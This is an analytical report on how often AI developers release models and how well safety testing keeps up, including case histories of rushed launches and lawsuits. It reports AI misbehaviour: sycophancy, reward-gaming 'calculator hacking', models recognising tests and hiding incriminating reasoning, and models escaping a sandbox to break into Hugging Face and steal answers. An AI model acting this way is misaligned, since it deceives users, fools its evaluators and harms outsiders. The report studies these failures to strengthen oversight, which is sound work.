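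Models keep changing after release. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then the standard ChatGPT model, in May and June 2026. The original version gave acceptable answers to 60% of difficult requests involving gore, the May version to 80% and the June version to 83%. Scores can also get worse. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 handled 95.9% of difficult self-harm requests acceptably, but in July it reported 91.7% for the same model, about twice as many failures. OpenAI cautions that it compares the latest versions of older models and that its graders and test sets change over time. Three older models have identical scores in the April and July system cards, so a change in the test is a less likely explanation, unless OpenAI copied the old figures.

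A developer who edits a model's instructions after the tests can also change the results a lot without changing the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated office tasks, where it caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, 18.8% of the time. When the instructions included OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%.

New tools have a similar effect. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a section to the model's system card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Such an agent has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that only responds to questions.

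GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal signals as it generates an answer and can stop a harmful one partway through. Those signals differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one. If engineers retrain a model, they may also have to retune its classifiers, and red-teaming of the old model and classifiers is then weaker evidence about the new ones.

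### Four weeks of testing, four weeks between releases

OpenAI's system cards give a good idea of its release pace in 2026. The last two dates in the table are when OpenAI added the products to Astra's system card.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Days since the previous dated release |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | |
| May and June | Two updates of GPT-5.5 Instant | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 77 |
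| 6 August | Updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT | 28 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 28 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| 29 September | Dots, agents that run on Astra | 7 |

A four-week test of GPT-5.6 that started on its release day would have ended the day OpenAI updated the model. The same test of the update would have ended the day Astra launched, and the same test of Astra would have ended on 1 October, after two more releases.

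If every release got its own four-week test, the average number of tests running at once would be 28 divided by the average number of days between releases. OpenAI made seven releases in the 159 days after GPT-5.5, or about one every 23 days, so an average of about 1.2 tests would be running at once, slightly more than a single team could keep up with. If a developer released four models in seven weeks, the average would be about 2.3.

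These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because OpenAI's releases varied greatly in importance and dots was not a new model. Old versions also stay in use. After the August update, people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, still had the July versions of Sol and Luna, so the July results remained relevant to them. But at least four models then shared two names, so an evaluator who reports a result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" needs to give the month as well.

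### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two accounts OpenAI published, explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

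Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the model even more sycophantic.

The combined model did well in offline evaluations, which are automated tests of things like maths, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related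 problems such as emotional reliance.

Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, instead reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone specifically warned that the model was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. In both accounts, staff had doubts and OpenAI overruled them because users seemed to like the model.

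The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before any user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder notes that the restored version also had sycophancy problems.

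ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But its investigation covered a much longer period than these few days, so it can't show how much harm this update did.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to change its training and system prompts, let more users try models before release and expand its evaluations. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, calls this initial explanation "paper thin". In its second account, OpenAI went further and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good, and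 to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Whether more time would have caught it

A longer A/B test with the same measurements would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, since users did like the model. A different measurement might have helped, such as comparing users' early enthusiasm with their satisfaction several weeks later. OpenAI said in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

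A direct test for sycophancy would have been much quicker. Suppose staff wrote 200 messages in which the user is wrong, and the old model wrongly agreed with 10% of them and the new one with 20%. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and both models could answer all the messages within an hour. A few extra days would have been useful if staff had spent them turning the testers' unease into a test like this, but not if they had only waited for more thumbs-up data.

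The episode is also mixed evidence for iterative deployment. Real use revealed the problem within three days, and OpenAI reversed the update within about five. But users had already tried the model in the A/B test, and OpenAI had not noticed the problem then. A developer that records only whether users liked a model learns little from giving it to a few people first.

OpenAI faced a similar choice with the August 2026 update. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new Sol gave acceptable answers 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the failure rate roughly tripled. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers about self-harm, and said it would investigate the difference. This time the trials at least measured the behaviour in question, so OpenAI had better grounds for the release than it had in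 2025, though it still isn't clear which result was right.

### Rerunning old attacks and searching for new ones

Software engineers keep a regression suite, a stored set of tests that they rerun after every change. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's retests of old jailbreaks on Astra as regression testing.

Regression suites are cheap and quick to run, and they catch old faults that retraining has brought back. They can't catch a fault nobody has written a test for, so a regression suite would have passed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. They also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI dropped two hacking scenarios from its August tests because models had become too good at them for the results to mean much.

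Automated red-teaming looks for new failures. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to attack GPT-5.6 with programs that relied on optimisation, reinforcement learning and extra computing power during the attack. It then tried the best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Because the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill, OpenAI could credit the safeguards when repairs stopped the jailbreak from working.

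This kind of search suits frequent releases because it can continue after launch, and OpenAI said it would run automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use. Repeating the whole search in the 28 days before the August update would have required about 1,040 chips running nonstop. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $1.4 million, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford for every update.

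The harder problem is giving a program a reliable way to check whether an attack has worked. A hacking task has a clear result, but recognising dangerous biological advice may take an expert. Automated attackers also miss some weaknesses, as UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 showed.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that uses ordinary conversations instead of attacks. OpenAI takes recent chats from users who allow it, removes identifying details and cuts each chat off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count the replies that contain each kind of bad behaviour, and their rate is the forecast for real use. After the launch, OpenAI can run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast. Once a developer has built the system,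 testing another version mostly takes computing time.

OpenAI tested this kind of forecast on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, covering 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might be forecast to occur 15 times or about 7. In GPT-5.6's system card, OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Those figures measure only how closely a simulation of GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.5's real behaviour, so they leave out the error that arises when people use a new model differently.

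In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. That assumption works well when little changes, but it can't predict a change. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption for 8.

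The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond. Engineers can reduce these differences. The method would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it if OpenAI had been using the method at the time.

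Simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles 100 million messages a day could have up to 500 cases of such behaviour daily that no forecast would detect, so red-teamers still have to search for rare, severe failures. The method also replays messages that people wrote to an older model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things. Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, a problem that builds up over weeks wouldn't appear.

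Comparing the old and new models' replies to the same message would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem, since flattery is visible in a single reply. But someone would still have had to write a grader for sycophancy or notice the pattern while reading the results.

Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI flagged any change that had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. At that threshold, testing 20 kinds of behaviour would produce about two false alarms per version if nothing had really changed. Staff who investigate false alarms every few weeks may start to dismiss real problems.

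OpenAI has improved the simulation so quickly that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts when it released GPT-5.6, because the two sets of figures were no longer comparable. To know how far to trust its forecasts, a developer has to keep at least one version of the method unchanged long enough to check its accuracy.

OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is weak, but an outsider could run it on every new version without waiting for the developer's data.

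### When an update needs a full retest

Developers need a rule for which updates get the full set of tests. In 2025, OpenAI checked a model for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons if it might be at the frontier, and it red-teamed frontier models and risky new products. Those criteria make sense for dangerous abilities, but they might not have covered the GPT-4o update. OpenAI expected that update to be "fairly subtle" and later concluded that no launch is really small.

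OpenAI only partly retested the August 2026 update. It reran most of its biology tests but skipped one of the three for the Critical threshold, because the other two results were below the threshold and, under its majority rule, the third couldn't change the outcome. It tested hacking skills on the near-final checkpoints. It did not rerun the tests for AI self-improvement because it judged the new Sol's general abilities similar to those of the July version, which was below the High threshold. The safeguards carried over from July, and the new system card has no section on outside red-teaming or deployment simulation.

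Most of these shortcuts look reasonable for one update but are riskier over a series. If each update is allowed a failure rate up to 10% higher than the previous one's, seven updates in a row can nearly double the failure rate without breaking the rule. A developer can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last fully retested version instead of the one just before it.

Small tests can also easily miss real differences between versions. OpenAI's scores for extremism are consistent with a test of 53 prompts, in which the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant would have failed three and the August version of Sol five. That difference could easily be chance. Failures would have to rise from three to about eleven for a standard statistical test to find the difference significant. Finding "no significant change" is therefore a poor reason to skip a full retest unless the quick test was large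 enough to detect a change that matters.

Developers would do better to tie each retest to what has changed. New training can affect almost anything, so it needs the widest set of tests. A new classifier mainly needs another round of jailbreak attempts, while a new tool mainly means retesting how the model behaves as an agent. Developers could also set a maximum age for each important test result, so that a long run of minor updates eventually leads to a full retest.

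### Models that recognise a rerun

Retesting assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete records of its own work came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment in about 27% of tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations.

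Rerunning old tests on an updated model can be misleading if the new version recognises more of them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 1% of those it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, it misbehaves in 8.2% of them overall. If the next version recognises 60%, the rate falls to 4.6%, although the model would behave the same as before in real use. The developer would see an improvement and might well skip further testing.

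Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and on only two of them did it have fast access to a checkpoint whose reasoning it could read. Astra's outputs mentioned that it might be being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because of this awareness and the short testing window.

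A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked simulated outside software projects, and it often considered whether its surroundings were fake. The attacks would be less alarming if Astra made them only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, but UK AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

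Replaying conversations used to avoid most of the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This advantage may be shrinking for agents. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a possible test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so test recognition probably doesn't explain most of its improvement.

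Every developer that reruns a test on a new version should make this kind of comparison, but it works only if the model's written reasoning shows when it has detected a possible test. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than earlier models did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If that trend continues, a later model could detect a test without writing anything about it, and developers using this comparison would count its good behaviour as genuine.

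## Releases made on a tight schedule

Weak or outdated test results matter most when a company has already set its launch date. Journalists, former employees and litigants have described several releases that seem to have been timed partly in response to a rival. These accounts often explain decisions that system cards leave out, but the evidence behind them ranges from sworn testimony to lawyers' summaries of old newspaper articles.

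### Bing and Bard

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft staged the release by admitting users from a waiting list. Within days, users found that Bing could turn hostile or declare strong feelings in long conversations. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot behave in unintended ways, and argued that a company can improve a product this new only by letting people use it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that nobody could have discovered this behavior in a laboratory.

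That seems doubtful. Some failures are so rare that only millions of users will find them, but one person could find this one by talking to the chatbot for an hour or two. A few testers told to hold conversations that long would probably have found it in a day, though months of testing with only short conversations could have missed it. Bing ran on GPT-4, which outside experts had already spent months testing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding the model to Bing so soon.

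Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. Google's leaders had declared a "code red" in December 2022 in response to ChatGPT's success. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the team in charge of the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scores products on their readiness in several categories. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness.

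Employees who tried Bard before the launch soon found serious faults. One wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February an employee posted an internal message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled members of her team who had concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that the decision wasn't solely hers. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

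The two accounts differ over Gennai's role, but in both Google knew of the objections and launched anyway. More testing would mostly have found more examples of faults the company had already decided to accept. It is less clear whether Google was right to accept them. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and Insurance Journal reports no injuries from the flying or diving advice. But employees also said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive faults in anything the company called an "experiment".

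### GPT-4o and the single week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google presented new Gemini models. In July the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry through their tests to meet the launch date, according to three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

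OpenAI staff completed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, in one week. The company had recently introduced these tests under its Preparedness Framework. Outside red-teamers had about two and a half months with the model before launch. Later accounts often leave out this distinction and give the impression that the model had one week of safety testing in total.

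A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, maintained that a week was enough to complete the tests. He said that in April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

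The fallback plan makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI could reasonably expect to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. It was also a sensible way to keep a fixed date from deciding which version went out. But the plan relied on somebody recognising a bad result in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time for analysis. The representative conceded that the schedule was "squeezed" and that "this (was) just not the best way to do it". His admissions are the best evidence in the story, since he had reason to defend his team's work. However, employees who complained about the single week had still expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody seems to have shown since that the tests missed a catastrophic ability.

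### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, connect his death to the hurried launch of GPT-4o. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They make these claims "upon information and belief", which in a lawsuit means that they have no first-hand knowledge, and they cite "reports" for the single week. The Washington Post's account supports a single week for the catastrophic-risk tests but doesn't mention months of planned testing or Altman personally overruling staff.

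A longer round of those tests would hardly have helped Adam, because they weren't about users in distress. The Raines' criticism of how OpenAI tested is more persuasive than their criticism of how long it took. They cite the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which includes GPT-4o's scores on requests for self-harm instructions. GPT-4o scored 100% on single-message tests but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested almost entirely with single messages. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

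If GPT-4o failed 26.5% of such conversations at its launch, ten of them would have given testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. OpenAI updated the model several times after launch, so the rate in May 2024 may have been different. Even so, it looks as if a different test would have caught this fault within days. The public had also seen Bing's chatbot behave much worse in long conversations 15 months before GPT-4o came out. According to Times of AI, OpenAI has argued that GPT-4o had extensive mental-health evaluations before its launch. It matters a great deal whether those included long conversations.

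OpenAI deliberately chose some of the behaviour that the Raines object to. Five days before the launch, it published the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. By the Raines' account, the previous guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The new rules required it to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines regard this as putting engagement before safety. The change is defensible, since a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. More testing might have revealed how the new rule worked in practice, but OpenAI adopted it on purpose.

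Other harms may be impossible to find before release. Adam used ChatGPT for about seven months, and no plausible pre-release test would last long enough to show how a teenager's reliance on a chatbot grows over that time. Such harm may also be rare. If it affected one user in a million each year (an invented figure), a month-long trial with 10,000 people would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a case, while a service with 500 million users would have about 500 cases a year.

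But Adam didn't start using ChatGPT regularly until four months after GPT-4o's launch, and by the time he died OpenAI had 11 months of evidence from real use. His parents allege that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but didn't stop it. If they are right, the more serious failure came after release. That would also be a problem for supporters of iterative deployment, because the approach works only if companies act on the warnings they get from real use.

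OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

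### Missing safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, the same week OpenAI added a popular image generator to ChatGPT. Google advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it didn't publish a model card, Google's name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) explain in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report on its safety evaluations and adversarial testing with every major release that advanced the state of the art. It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

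Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. The card was six pages long, and Google postponed the full technical report and the results of its dangerous-capability tests. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the next day, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that an AI governance expert had called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

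In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes the company's reply that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British government's testers had examined the model, so the public waited about five months to find out. The signatories also asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model. Google had called the first version a "preview" and saved its detailed report for the final one, although people were already using the model. It had used a similar label for Bard, which it introduced as an experiment.

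OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a safety report. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. The argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to add much to the risk from a stronger one that has passed its tests. It is much less convincing for other kinds of behaviour. An update to GPT-4o that came out the same month was sycophantic, even though it wasn't a new frontier model.

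Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies which can't keep their own reporting promises are "clearly releasing models too quickly". The newsletter Transformer raised the concern that they might not be doing basic safety tests. The missing documents are better evidence for Bankston's view than for Transformer's. Google probably did test Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch, as it claimed, but it evidently didn't delay the release to finish its report on the tests, which was six pages long and came out three weeks later. Meanwhile, people were starting to rely on the model, and outsiders couldn't check Google's assurances about it. There is no known victim of either of these launches whom an earlier report would have protected.

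### GPT-5.6 and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, a month after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Private red-teamers had more than a month to test it, an unusually long window. That same month, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a locked-down test environment inside the company. According to Fortune (2026), they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. Safety experts told Fortune that the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development.

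It's hard to blame this on a short testing window. The models escaped during an internal test, so several more weeks of testing in the same environment would have given them more chances to escape. Sol's frequent cheating in METR's evaluation was far less serious than breaking into another company, but in both cases the models tried to succeed by forbidden means. Testers had enough time to discover that tendency, but OpenAI needed a test environment that could contain it.

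*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. They also accuse it of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and they cite its own admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, developers may have to consider that testing can harm outsiders as well as protect them.

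### What witnesses swore and what courts found

The best sworn evidence about safety reviews comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and found that Kwon's account didn't match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

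Her testimony is strong evidence that the review was in doubt, but also evidence that it took place. It happened because one executive checked what another had told her, which is unreliable protection for any company.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more serious accusation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer answered that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he had been asked to assume the conduct occurred, his answer is not evidence that it did. If Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony contradicts the claim that nobody reviewed it.

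On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). According to DW, the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

The Raine case is still at an early stage. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court order on coordinating the lawsuits, lists it with several others. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits in July, with at least as many more expected and years of litigation ahead. In August, the judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

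| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google | The Raines | Alleged |
| OpenAI cut months of planned testing to a week | The Raines | Alleged; OpenAI's representative confirmed a single week for the catastrophic-risk tests, but not in court |
| Altman refused staff more time for red-teaming | The Raines | Alleged |
| Altman wrongly said that lawyers had excused a model from safety review | Murati | Testified under oath |
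| The safety board reviewed that model anyway | Murati | Testified under oath |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Musk's lawyer | Contended at trial, with no finding |
| OpenAI tests its models too little between releases | Eight states | Alleged |
| Musk sued too late | Jury and judge | Found |

No court has yet found that an AI company tested a model for too short a time. The coordinated cases could produce much better evidence than newspaper reporting has, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. A dated test plan for GPT-4o from early 2024 would show whether OpenAI intended to spend months testing the model.

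### Unreported launches and interested witnesses

Reporters rarely investigate a hurried launch that goes well. Suppose a company hurries 20 of its 40 launches, and two hurried launches and two unhurried ones go badly. Hurrying made no difference, but if insiders contact reporters only about the hurried failures, the public hears of two bad launches, both rushed, and blames the rush. The bias can also favor hurried launches. If a short test misses a weakness that criminals exploit for a year, and nobody traces their crimes to the model, the launch will look like a success.

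Many of the people who describe these launches also have something to gain. Musk owned a competing AI company and could have benefited from a verdict that held OpenAI back, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman testified that he thought Musk was jealous and trying to beat OpenAI down, Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Murati has also founded a rival company, although she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a former board member who testified about the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without communicating with the board, works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

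Some witnesses speak against their own interests. Markov, one of 12 former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Musk's case, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Others may have good reasons to stay anonymous. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees publicly asked AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that those workers could warn the public about risks. But readers can't judge what an unnamed person could have seen, or whether that person had recently lost a dispute at work.

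Repetition can make thin evidence look stronger. The anonymous remark about GPT-4o's launch party first appeared in the Washington Post in 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeated it in 2025 alongside the Financial Times report on shorter testing, and the Raines quoted it in their lawsuit. It also appears in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), next to the allegation that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week. The eight state lawsuits also share lawyers and long identical passages. Dozens of lawsuits about GPT-4o may therefore depend on what three people told one newspaper.

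## Releases delayed, restricted or cancelled

Safety concerns sometimes delay a model that a company is keen to sell, but there were few clear examples before 2026. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but it seems to have planned most of that time in advance.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* describes this as the second delay in four weeks and reports that Sam Altman wanted extra safety tests and more time to review high-risk areas. No failed test seems to have prompted the decision. But OpenAI can't recall weights once people have copied them, so any fault found after release would have remained in those copies. The delay also put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers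 with surprise delay of open model* notes that on the same day the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K2, which reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding benchmarks. OpenAI released its model in early August, less than a month later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users. FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept it private because of "exploitation risks". Mythos was Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, and a tool that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. If defenders get it first, they can fix some of the flaws before criminals have a comparable tool. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security professionals, at about the same time.

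Longer testing probably wouldn't have changed Anthropic's decision, because the problem was what the model could do. Another month of tests would mostly have produced more evidence of the same ability. To sell the model widely, Anthropic needed safeguards that could stop criminals from using that ability.

Anthropic released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. This was presumably Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product, said at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The public therefore waited about two months, longer than any outside testing window a developer has disclosed since GPT-4o. During that time, Anthropic gave up wider sales of its strongest model but could keep selling its older ones.

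### The breach at Hugging Face

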